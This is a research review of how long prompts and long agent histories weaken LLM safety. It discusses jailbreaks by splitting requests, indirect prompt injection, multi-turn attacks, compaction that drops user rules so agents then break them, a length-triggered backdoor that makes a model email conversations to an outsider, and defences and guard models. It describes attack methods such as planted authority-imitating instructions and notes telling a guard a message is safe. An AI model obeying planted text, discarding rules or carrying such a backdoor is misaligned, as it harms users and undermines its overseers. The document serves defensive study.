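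An attacker can divide a request only so finely before the model fails to piece it together. Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, tested eight reasoning models on logic problems of up to 22 steps and 62,000 tokens, and all eight fell to chance as the number of steps grew. Combining two to four fragments is easy by comparison, particularly when the neutral request refers to the inserted passages. Disguise also limits the attacker. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that rewriting a set of tasks to hide their purpose can weaken or change the attacker's request. Both limits will shrink as models improve, unless the models also get better at judging the result.

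### What more reasoning buys

Developers can choose how much some models reason before answering. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120b at three reasoning settings. The table gives safety ratios as percentages, averaged over the three ways of dividing a request.

| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning tokens | No filler | 64,000 tokens | Average over seven lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 72 | 12 | 27 |
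| Medium | 220 | 91 | 40 | 65 |
| High | 599 | 92 | 63 | 80 |

Raising reasoning effort from medium to high gained almost nothing without filler but gained 23 points at 64,000 tokens, so the extra reasoning mainly made up for the length of the prompt. Even at high effort, the model completely fulfilled more than a third of the requests at that length.

The researchers describe the improvement as costly because high effort takes about 12 times as many reasoning tokens as low effort. But 599 tokens are less than 1% of a 64,000-token prompt. The extra computation is small for a developer who already pays to process such prompts, though users have to wait while the model reasons. Reasoning adds proportionally more computation to short prompts, but medium effort gave nearly all the benefit there.

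Reasoning doesn't help equally against all harmful requests. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning length of open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The results on plainly harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused around 70% of them at every reasoning length. Zaremba and colleagues, however, saw a nearly steady improvement when they combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the model on its worst tenth of responses.

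One possible explanation is that a model can judge a plain request immediately, but must first work out what a disguised or divided one means. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* offers some support, showing in experiments on four open models that the written reasoning influences whether the model refuses. A chat model that writes no reasoning has to decide before its first word, when it may not yet have put the fragments together. GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning stage, had an average safety ratio of only 24% on divided requests without filler.

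A model's reasoning can also leak harmful content. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, safety on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. This is hard to avoid when the model has to infer the objective, because it must combine the pieces before it can recognise that the result is harmful. Fu and colleagues publish examples in which GPT-oss-20b sets out the combined procedure in its reasoning and then refuses to give it. Anyone who runs an open model can read that reasoning.

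A short instruction can also improve safety. The researchers added a system prompt that told models to consider the potential harm of the combined information. Averaged over all divided requests and lengths, the safety ratio rose from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report from the project, describes the failures as an "activation gap", meaning that the models can recognise the harm but often don't do so unprompted. The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-oss-20b fit that description well, but GPT-4.1 still fulfilled about a quarter of the requests. The instruction also told all three models exactly what to look for.

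The instruction made two of the models refuse more harmless questions on sensitive subjects. GPT-5.2's rate of complete refusals rose from 2.3% to 13.3%, and GPT-oss-20b's rose from 4.7% to 11.7%. GPT-4.1's rate fell slightly.

### An analyst with dangerous documents

An engineer at a water company might give an assistant 500 maintenance logs, manuals and incident reports, and ask for a full account of how a failure could spread through the network. Together, her documents may describe how to cause one. Her prompt, like the attacker's in the experiments, combines a neutral request with scattered passages.

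An inferred objective depends on two inferences, first about what the passages add up to and then, from that, about what the user wants. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the second inference was always correct because they built every divided request from a harmful one. A model that refused whenever a prompt contained the parts of something dangerous would have scored 100%. With the engineer, that model would be right about what the passages add up to but wrong about what the engineer wants.

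If a harmless user's prompt were identical to an attacker's, a model that saw only the prompt could not treat the two differently. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* similarly concludes that when harmless requests arrive in groups that look like an attacker's, strengthening a monitoring system's protection necessarily blocks more harmless users.

How much this matters depends on what share of such users are attackers. Suppose one in 1,000 prompts with dangerous combinations comes from an attacker, and a model refuses every attacker and 13.3% of everyone else. It would refuse about 133 legitimate users for every attacker it stopped. If one in ten of these prompts came from an attacker, slightly under half of its refusals would be correct. The 13.3% is GPT-5.2's refusal rate on sensitive questions, and it might well refuse more often when given the engineer's documents.

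Long prompts also create more accidental combinations. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of documents, so 500 documents form 124,750 pairs. If one pair in a million (an invented rate) suggested something dangerous, and the pairs were independent, about 12% of 500-document prompts would contain at least one such pair. A model that became very good at spotting connections would find many that nobody intended.

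To refuse correctly, a model therefore needs more evidence than the fact that the passages fit together. It could use evidence about the user, such as a verified employer or a developer's instructions describing what the application is for, as long as an attacker can't forge it.

The decision whether to refuse could also depend on how much harm the answer could do and how much it would add to the documents. If one of the engineer's manuals already sets out the whole sequence, refusing to summarise it protects almost nobody. If the model has to supply a missing step, the answer contains something new, whoever asked for it. Catastrophic potential harm may justify refusing even the engineer. In less extreme cases, the model could explain which parts of the network are vulnerable and how to protect them, without setting out how to attack them.

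The safety ratio counts such a partial answer as safe, and the measure of excessive refusals counts only complete refusals, so neither existing score measures whether the engineer got the help she needed.

The design of *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) could be adapted to test this. The paper takes 167 image-prompt pairs that are harmful only in combination and replaces the image, the prompt or both with a harmless counterpart. Doing the same with text fragments would show whether a model refuses because one passage sounds alarming, which is a real possibility since more than half of the divided requests contained such a passage. Testing the engineer's case would also require changing only the evidence about who is asking.

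## Untrusted documents and long agent histories

In the attacks described so far, the attacker writes the prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a document, web page or tool result, and the model reads them while doing a task for a user. Some academics, for example, have hidden white text in their manuscripts asking AI reviewers for a good score. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) credits the definition of indirect prompt injection to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues.

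A hostile page is short enough to fit even in the context windows of early 2023, but a longer window could make the attack worse by holding text from more authors, keeping planted text in context for longer, and allowing more text between the user's instructions and the point where the model acts.

### The chance of reading a hostile document

Suppose again that one document in 1,000 is hostile. A window that holds 1,000 independent documents then has a 63% chance of containing at least one hostile document.

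Real documents are rarely independent. Pages from one website or messages from one email thread share authors, so hostile documents tend to cluster. If the 1,000 documents came from 100 sources with ten documents each, and one source in 1,000 was hostile throughout, the model would have only a 9.5% chance of meeting a hostile source, but if it met one it would read ten hostile documents. Attackers can also target particular users by writing pages to match likely search queries. Those pages enter the context window when someone makes such a search, so these users encounter hostile documents at a far higher rate than average.

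A model that reads a hostile document may not follow its instructions. If the model follows each planted instruction with probability q, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − 0.001q)^1,000. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) covers 5,200 runs with 13 models. The models followed instructions planted in web pages 3.9% of the time when they received the pages as plain text. With q at 3.9%, the chance of a successful attack is 3.8%, compared with a 63% chance of exposure. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a month would still have about 380 compromised tasks.

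In the same study, the models followed only 1.1% of the instructions when they received the page's HTML and 0.2% when they received the raw server response. These formats are much longer, and some models failed because the page didn't fit in their context window, an accidental protection that a larger window would remove.

### Injection success in longer documents

The calculation above assumes that q stays constant as the window fills. Few experiments test this, because most prompt injection benchmarks use texts of a few hundred words or less. Two papers from 2026 vary the length while keeping the task the same.

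In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) took 694 questions about encyclopedic passages of roughly 100 to 300 words. They had a language model expand each passage to an average of 4,032 words (about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens) on the same topic. They then ran five kinds of injection on three open models, with and without defences. The table shows average attack success rates in per cent. The last two columns show results with the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's question after the passage.

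| Model | Short, no defence | Long, no defence | Short, sandwich | Long, sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87 | 87 | 62 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 76 | 29 | 25 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76 | 73 | 33 | 28 |

Without a defence, passage length made almost no difference to the attacks' success. With the sandwich defence, the attacks did slightly worse in longer passages. But against two other defences, which only add a warning about instructions in the text, success rates rose with length, from 43% to 81% for one and from 51% to 80% for the other.

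One explanation is that the longer passage dilutes a warning at the start of the prompt, while a question repeated at the end stays close to where the answer begins. That would support the idea that distance from the original instructions matters, but the sandwich and the warnings also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate distance. The sandwich was also less effective when Phan and colleagues used a stronger attack, with two planted passages written to match the document's topic. On Llama-3.1-70B, that attack's success rate against the sandwich rose from 16% in short passages to 40% in long ones.

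*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used longer documents, of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. In its length experiment, a model reviewed a scientific paper containing a planted instruction to give it a high score. The model received the abstract alone, the abstract and two other sections, or the full paper. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B without a defence, for the same model with a warning in the prompt, and for MetaSecAlign 8B, a version fine-tuned to resist injections.

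| Text supplied | No defence | Warning | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92 | 93 | 0 |
| Abstract and two sections | 93 | 90 | 2 |
| Full paper, length experiment | 98 | 98 | 78 |
| Full paper, main results | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last two rows should agree, but they don't. The full-paper figures in the length experiment match the main results averaged over all four of the benchmark's tasks (paper review, résumé screening, code review and email summarisation). Those averages were probably copied into the wrong table. The main results for paper review alone show an even larger increase for MetaSecAlign, from 0% to 100%, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

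Both studies suggest that length matters mainly for models that resist planted instructions in short text, because they may stop resisting in long text. An undefended model that already obeys 92% of planted instructions in an abstract can hardly get worse. Liu and colleagues say their experiment doesn't identify the cause, and name dilution and position as two plausible factors.

The leading commercial models have some resistance of their own, but neither study tested them at different text lengths. On its full-length documents, *LongPIBench* reports that an attack imitating a message from someone in authority had an average success rate of 61% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6, compared with 8% when the documents contained no planted instruction. The wording of the planted text may matter more than the document's length. On GPT-4.1, simpler injections in email threads worked at most 2% of the time,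 while the imitation of authority worked 68%.

Neither experiment varied the number of documents, so they don't show whether a hostile page is more dangerous among 500 harmless ones than on its own. They also used at most a few per cent of a million-token window.

### Where an agent meets the planted text

Liu and colleagues also tested the planted instruction at different positions in the documents, using Llama-3.1-8B and 100 documents for each task. In code reviews, its success rate rose from 53% on the first line to 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. In papers, it rose from 92% in the introduction to 100% in later sections. The differences for emails were small enough to be due to chance, and every attack on résumés succeeded.

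If the user's instructions come first, these results fit the idea that their influence weakens with distance. But the positions differed in more than distance. In the email task, for example, the middle position was inside an attachment. Shah and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the same model for harmful requests, which worked best at the beginning of the prompt. The two kinds of attack may behave differently because a harmful request has to get past refusal training, while a planted instruction has to compete with the user's request.

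For an agent, position can also mean the step at which it receives the hostile text. Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks, such as checking a calendar or reading a file, and planted an instruction in the result of one of its first five tool calls. The table shows the outcomes.

| Tool call with the planted text | Followed it | Resisted it | Never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
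| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The success rate fell from 60% to zero, mostly because the agent had finished before it reached the planted text. Each task needed only three tool calls, so the agent had little reason to make a fourth. When the agent did reach the text, it followed the instruction in 12 of 18 runs at the first call and 2 of 7 at the third. These runs are too few to show that later instructions are weaker. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the planted text, partly because it made fewer tool calls.

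In long tasks, stopping early no longer protects an agent, since one that makes hundreds of tool calls will read far more outside text. Planted text that stays in the window may also influence the agent at any later step. If, for illustration, the agent had an independent 0.5% chance of following the text at each step, its chance of following it at least once in 200 steps would be 63%. In practice, an agent that has ignored an instruction once will probably keep ignoring it, so the true increase would be smaller. An experiment could measure the increase by planting the same text early in tasks of different lengths and recording when, if ever, the agent acts on it. *LongPIBench* leaves such delayed effects to future work.

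### Long conversations

A long history can also build up between a model and a hostile user. A conversation can be long in turns, in tokens or in both. Five short exchanges may total 1,500 tokens, while one turn with an attached report may contain 100,000. More turns let an attacker adapt to the model's replies and add more of those replies to the model's context. More tokens may dilute instructions or give the attacker room for more examples. Studies of long conversations mostly vary the number of turns.

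Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, tested what happens after an attacker has sent one jailbreak. They used four known attacks on 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet, with 320 harmful questions from HarmBench. When the first attack worked, they asked 11 related follow-up questions, for instance about the details of one step in the answer. Depending on the first attack, these follow-ups succeeded 53% to 65% of the time on average across the 15 models, and 10% to 18% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet.

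Yang and colleagues also followed each first question with ten unrelated harmful ones, whether or not the first attack had worked. On average, 9% to 12% of the questions failed as a first question but got a harmful answer as a follow-up. They describe these answers as a "free lunch" for the attacker. But the 3,200 follow-ups were drawn from only 320 questions, so the models received each question about ten more times, and Nguyen and colleagues showed that repetition alone can raise a success rate considerably.

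Despite the paper's title, most of its experiments stopped at two turns and none went beyond five. A two-turn conversation fits in a short context window, although the paper presents the attack as a danger of long ones.

In a newer and larger comparison, Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with both single prompts and conversations. Cisco reports attack success rates from 2% to 65% for single prompts and from 8% to 88% for conversations. The study used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

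Conversations worked better than single prompts on some models and worse on others. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the success rate on Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 55 points higher in conversations. On Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, it fell from 34% with single prompts to 8% in conversations. (DIGIT also gives that model's drop as 35 points, which doesn't match those rates.) The two rates differed by more than 15 points on eight of the 15 models.

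Conley and Chang conclude that the success rate for single prompts may not be enough on its own to guide security decisions. Their results support this but provide much less evidence about the effect of length. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attackers in the conversations took on personas, rephrased requests after a refusal and used ambiguity to mislead the model. A model could do worse in this test because the attacker adapted, because there were more attempts, or because earlier turns had changed its behaviour.

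Kevin Zwaan, a hacker, says he persuaded Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write malware in a 19,000-word conversation that took about eight hours, according to Techzine. He targeted how the model described itself, presenting its safety rules as oppression. Techzine's reporter saw some passages that fitted his story, but there is no independent test of his claim. The conversation was about 24,000 to 32,000 tokens long, too much for the context windows of early 2023 but a small part of a million-token window.

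Zwaan also claims that pasting the whole conversation into 100 new sessions would make about 80 of them compliant. If that is right, the accumulated text is the main reason the model complies, and an attacker needs to spend the eight hours only once. An experimenter could test the claim by sending a model the same words either as one pasted document or as a real exchange of turns. To test length separately, they could keep the number of turns the same and lengthen the harmless parts of each message.

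### Instructions lost in compaction

Long agent histories can also lose information even without an attacker. When agent software compacts a history into a summary, the model no longer receives whatever the summary leaves out (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). The software often compacts well before the window is full because models become less accurate as the context grows (*Slipstream*, 2026).

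Compaction can easily lose an instruction such as "never email anyone outside the company". The instruction may be thousands of tokens old and unrelated to the current step, so a summary written to help the agent finish its task may omit it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks that ended with a request to break such a rule. With the whole history in context, no model broke the rule in any run. After one compaction, the average violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models were never given the rule, they took the prohibited action 47% of the time.

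Whether the summary kept the rule explains most of this. Including the runs with attacks on the summary, the agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs in which the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 in which it didn't. Chen also had some models write summaries for others. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's, so its good result came largely from how it summarised.

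Length alone did not produce the same effect. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a history of 5,900 tokens with no compaction. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and adding the rule back brought the rate down to 0%. But 5,900 tokens is short, so the test is weak evidence about histories of several hundred thousand tokens. Chen cites a 2026 paper by Gamage, which found that agents also obey prohibitions less as a conversation gets longer and attributes this to dilution.

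Compaction raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for prohibitions that models tend to respect anyway, such as not disclosing personal data. Rules were at risk in a user's instruction, a memory entry or a tool result, but safe in the developer's system message because agent software usually doesn't summarize that message.

The main experiment used very short summaries, which made losses more likely. When Chen varied the length limit, violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word ones. But the problem also appeared in existing software. With the standard summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, the violation rate reached 95% for DeepSeek-V4 and 70% for GLM-5.1, in 20 runs each.

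An attacker can also try to cause the loss by planting text in a tool result to get a legitimate instruction left out of the summary, whereas indirect injection usually adds an instruction to the context. With fixed wording, this attack did not raise the violation rate on average (28%, compared with 30% for ordinary compaction). Tuning the wording for each model worked much better. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tuned attack raised the violation rate for the company rules to 65%, compared with 40% for an equally long planted document that contained no instruction for the summariser.

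*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied longer and more realistic work. In one of its benchmarks, an agent rebuilds a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as they were to drop descriptions of what to build. An agent won't necessarily break a rule that its summary omits, since it may never have a reason to.

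A developer could easily miss these losses. For the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to compare, task scores hardly changed whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover the state of its work by rereading its files, but a rule the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else.

A longer window helps the defender here. At a limit of 160,000 tokens, the GPT models in the study compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000, they did so at most twice, which leaves far fewer chances to lose a rule. An attacker also needs more text to force a compaction. But hostile text from a web page stays in the context longer too. A developer can't protect the user's rules while letting planted text expire unless the software records who wrote each piece of text.

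### A backdoor that responds to length

Input length can also trigger a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only under a chosen condition, usually a particular word or phrase. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo added fine-tuning examples in which long inputs led to harmful outputs, and the model learned to switch behaviour above a certain length.

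Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that as few as 90 training examples were enough to plant a backdoor. In one demonstration, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email its contents to an outsider in 75% of trials. Nobody had to type anything suspicious to trigger this, because ordinary conversations eventually get that long. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after further training on an unrelated task.

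The trigger is the distance between the tokens the model attends to, not the raw number of tokens. Models track word order by giving each token a position number. When the researchers spaced these numbers further apart in short inputs, the backdoor activated in 82% of cases with double spacing and in all cases with triple spacing. Padding that the model's attention ignored did not activate it.

The attack requires access to the training data, while an indirect injection requires only a page that the model will read. It doesn't depend on large windows, since 700 tokens would have fitted in any window of early 2023. With a million-token window, an attacker could try setting the threshold above the length of most safety tests, but the published demonstration doesn't show whether a backdoor would work reliably at that length.

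## Defences and how they hold up as prompts grow

A developer can defend against long-prompt attacks by training the model, adding text to prompts, screening prompts with a separate classifier, or limiting prompt length. Some defences might stop an attack at any length, while others only make the attacker write a longer prompt. The second kind works while the required prompt is too long for the context window, but windows grow, and an attacker can often shorten the prompt by combining the attack with another jailbreak.

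### Training the model to refuse

For many-shot jailbreaking, the power law helps distinguish defences that make the attacker use more examples from defences that make extra examples useless. The first kind raises the intercept, while the second would bring the exponent down to zero. Anil and colleagues tracked both during ordinary safety training (supervised learning on example answers and reinforcement learning) and found that the intercept rose but the exponent did not fall.

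Reinforcement learning can also change how strongly a model concentrates its probability on a few likely words, which could move the curve without making the model any safer. The researchers checked for this by recalculating the curve at several settings of temperature, a parameter that controls this concentration. The curve shifted little compared with its rise during reinforcement learning.

A higher intercept helps more when the exponent α is smaller. If C rises by 10% and K is 0, the attacker needs 21% more examples when α is 0.5, but 2.6 times as many when α is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a deployed model with a limited context window. But they doubt that the protection would last, because combining the attack with another jailbreak lowers the intercept again.

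They also trained models on the attack itself. The supervised training prompts had 1 to 10 examples and covered every combination of harmless and harmful example questions, example answers and final questions. The answer to the final question was always harmless. They then tested the model on attacks with up to 30 examples. Training made harmful answers less likely in prompts with few examples, but adding examples still made them more likely at roughly the same rate as before.

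Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave a similar result. The training penalised harmful answers to prompts with up to 10 examples, but the exponent stayed about the same even when these prompts made up half of the training mix. Neither method changed the floor K significantly.

These results don't rule out targeted training as a defence. The training prompts were much shorter than the attacks that succeeded against the finished Claude 2.0. The researchers also measured only the log-probabilities of prepared answers, which depend mostly on wording. A model that learned to refuse firmly at every prompt length could therefore still have a falling curve. Attack success rates after the targeted training would have helped show whether it worked.

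### A flatter slope on a small model

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who was one of the original researchers, report a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including harmless conversations, number-sequence tasks and many-shot attacks of 8 to 65 shots that ended with an appropriate answer.

They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the provider strips the standard user and assistant markers from the user's text. An attacker can respond by inventing new markers, so half of the attacks in the training data used invented markers.

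The table shows the percentage of final answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated as appropriate. The attacks had 48 examples, except for the third set of harmful questions, where they had 28. Fine-tuning used other examples from the first set and the insults, but none from the second or third set.

| Attack | Original model | Original, markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, markers stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
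| Harmful questions, first set | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, third set | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Stripping the markers stopped the attacks with harmful questions, but not the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model couldn't make sense of the invented markers. If so, sanitisation would help larger models less. That fits the earlier results on Claude 2.0, where changing the markers made the attack slightly more effective, if anything.

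Fine-tuning also changed the slope. On three of the four datasets, adding examples no longer made the harmful answers more likely. On the first set of harmful questions, it still did, though slowly. The logarithm of the negative log-likelihood started at 0.10 and fell by about 0.011 with each doubling of the number of examples, or by 0.013 with the markers stripped. If the attack starts to work at a value of 0, it needs about 550 examples with the markers and 200 without them.

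Ackerman and Panickssery project an attack of about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the context window of Llama-3.1-8B, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But the model's window is about 128,000 tokens, so the attack would fit easily.

The projection also depends heavily on the assumed threshold. With the markers stripped, the original model still answered appropriately 99% of the time at a value of −0.06. If the attack on the fine-tuned model started to work only at that value, it would need about 5,000 examples with the markers stripped, instead of 200. At 125 tokens each, these would total about 630,000 tokens, which is too many for Llama-3.1-8B's context window but would fit in a million-token window.

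Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their better result to the invented markers in the training data, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The lengths of the training and test attacks may matter just as much. They trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested on at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested on attacks three times as long as any in their training data. The newer study therefore shows that training can flatten the curve within the lengths it covers, but does not show whether the curve stays flat beyond them. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might fix any weakness at greater lengths. If so, a developer might have to repeat the training each time the context window grew.

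The study also provides some evidence that stopping the attack doesn't have to damage useful in-context learning. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a test that required working out from examples alone how to label strings of ones and zeros. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. But it did worse in long, harmless conversations, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time. One simple task on a small model doesn't show whether a developer could train a leading model this way without side effects.

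Two later methods, MTSA and MUSE, train models to resist harmful conversations with several turns. In tests by Chen and colleagues, MTSA lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 64% to 28%, and MUSE lowered it to 25%. These rates are for a single prompt length, so they can't show whether either method changed the slope. MUSE also raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, from 9% to 28%.

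### Adding text to the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add text to each prompt. Anil and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0. One put 20 harmful questions with refusals before the user's prompt. The other put a warning about possible tricks before the prompt and a short reminder after it. Against an attack with 205 examples, the refusals cut the success rate from 61% to 54%, and the warning and reminder cut it to 2%.

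The paper's main text says these figures are for requests about deception, but its appendix says the 256 test questions came from all four harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended attack had succeeded on 73% of deception requests and an average of 59% across the four categories.

The refusals helped a little at every attack length from 8 to 205 examples, while the warnings kept the attack's success rate low throughout. Adding more refusals as the attack gets longer might help, but the researchers consider a defence that needs such adjustment impractical. They left measuring any loss of usefulness from the warnings to future work, and they didn't test an attacker who knows about the warnings and writes the examples to counter them.

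SafeEnd, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, adds a single example consisting of a harmful request and a short refusal. The developer puts it between the user's question and the model's answer. The example is the same for every prompt and model. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, in per cent, for many-shot jailbreaking and for Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over several turns.

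| Model | Many-shot, no defence | Many-shot, SafeEnd | Crescendo, no defence | Crescendo, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 77.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 48.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 57.0 | 0 |

The paper labels all these results as coming from attacks with 32 examples, but that can't be right for every model. In a separate experiment, Qwen's undefended rate was 22% with 32 examples and rose to 39.5% as the attack got longer, while Llama's 63.5% occurred with 64 examples. The many-shot figures for these two models are probably their highest rates at any length.

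SafeEnd's success did not depend on the number of examples. Between 32 and 256 examples, the attack succeeded at most 4.2% of the time on Llama and 3.5% on Qwen. The highest rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were 2.1% and 2.5%. But the prompts may have been fairly short. The paper reports average lengths of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens for eight models, which is at most about 0.5% of a million-token window.

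The explanation that Chen and colleagues give builds on their account of the attack, in which harmful examples gradually move the model's internal state away from the region where it refuses. A refusal should push it back:

ΔZ ≈ ΔZ_harm + ΔZ_safe.

They argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to answer a wide range of harmful requests in much the same way. On their account, an explicit refusal pushes the model strongly in one direction, while the harmful examples push it more weakly and in more scattered directions. They report no measurement of this push.

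The formula also leaves out the order of the text. The many-shot attack on Llama succeeded 58% of the time with the safe example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. A sum of two pushes would be the same in all three cases. The model also processes each token using only the text before it, so an example placed after the user's question cannot change the model's internal state at that question, as the paper says it does. It can only affect what comes afterwards, including the start of the answer.

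A simpler explanation is that text close to the answer has more influence. This would also explain why the 20 refusals at the start of the prompt did so little to protect Claude 2.0, and why repeating the user's question after a document protected against planted instructions better than a warning at the start did. Text at the end has a further advantage as prompts grow, because it stays the same distance from the answer however much an attacker writes before it.

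SafeEnd appears to have only small side effects. Llama's average score on seven benchmarks of general ability and long-context performance fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and the extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 examples. Refusals of harmless requests hardly changed on Llama. On Qwen, they doubled on one of two tests, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

The experiments don't include an attacker who knows about SafeEnd. Since the safe example is fixed and public, an attacker could test prompts against it to find ones that make the model disregard it. Chen and colleagues list more adaptive attackers as a subject for future work. So far, the near-zero rates apply only to attacks designed without the defence in mind.

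### Guard models on long prompts

A guard model can screen the prompt before the main model answers it. Many-shot prompts should be easy to detect because they are full of harmful text, and in *Rapid Response* (2024), input classifiers blocked every plain many-shot attack. But a guard that is itself a language model can follow instructions in the text it checks. When the researchers added a note to each user message telling the guard that the message was safe, the attack got past Llama Guard 2, an open guard model from Meta.

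A single harmful passage in a long, harmless text presents a different problem. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 guards on it, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. They measured unsafe recall, the share of unsafe inputs that a guard flags, and safe recall, the share of safe inputs that it lets through. They used two sets of prompts, with lengths from 256 to 32,768 words:

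- In the first, neutral Wikipedia text surrounds a safe or unsafe passage. As the prompt grows, the passage makes up a smaller share of it.
- In the second, an unsafe passage repeats until it fills the prompt. The prompt grows, but the unsafe share stays the same.

Average unsafe recall fell from 76% to 25% in the set that diluted the harmful passage and from 85% to 68% in the set that repeated it, so dilution probably accounts for most of the failure. However, the comparison may understate the effect of length, because repetition also gives the guard many more chances to detect the passage.

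The next table shows the results for six guards on the first set, in per cent.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84 | 81 | 69 | 80 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92 | 87 | 50 | 78 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88 | 80 | 33 | 95 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66 | 26 | 15 | 98 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86 | 14 | 0 | 57 |
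| ShieldGemma-9B | 41 | 7 | 0 | 100 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the largest model tested, was the most robust, but it still missed nearly a third of the unsafe passages at the greatest length. WildGuard did slightly better on short prompts but much worse on long ones, partly because the researchers counted outputs without a usable verdict as errors. At 32,768 words, these made up about 40% of its outputs. A developer could block prompts that produce no verdict, but this would also block many harmless ones.

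The effect depends little on the type of filler. In a smaller test with six guards, unsafe recall also fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was conversations, computer code or Chinese text. Filler related to the unsafe passage hid it slightly less well than random filler did, perhaps because it kept the guard focused on the subject. The guards were generally better at detecting unsafe passages at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle.

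### Evidence from attention

To find out why recall falls, Chen, Wu and Hu examined six open guards at the point of verdict. As prompts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. This fall was much smaller than the 128-fold growth in prompt length, so the guards still partly picked out the passage, but not enough to maintain recall. The gap between their scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. When the repeated passages filled the prompt, neither the attention share nor the score gap fell in this way.

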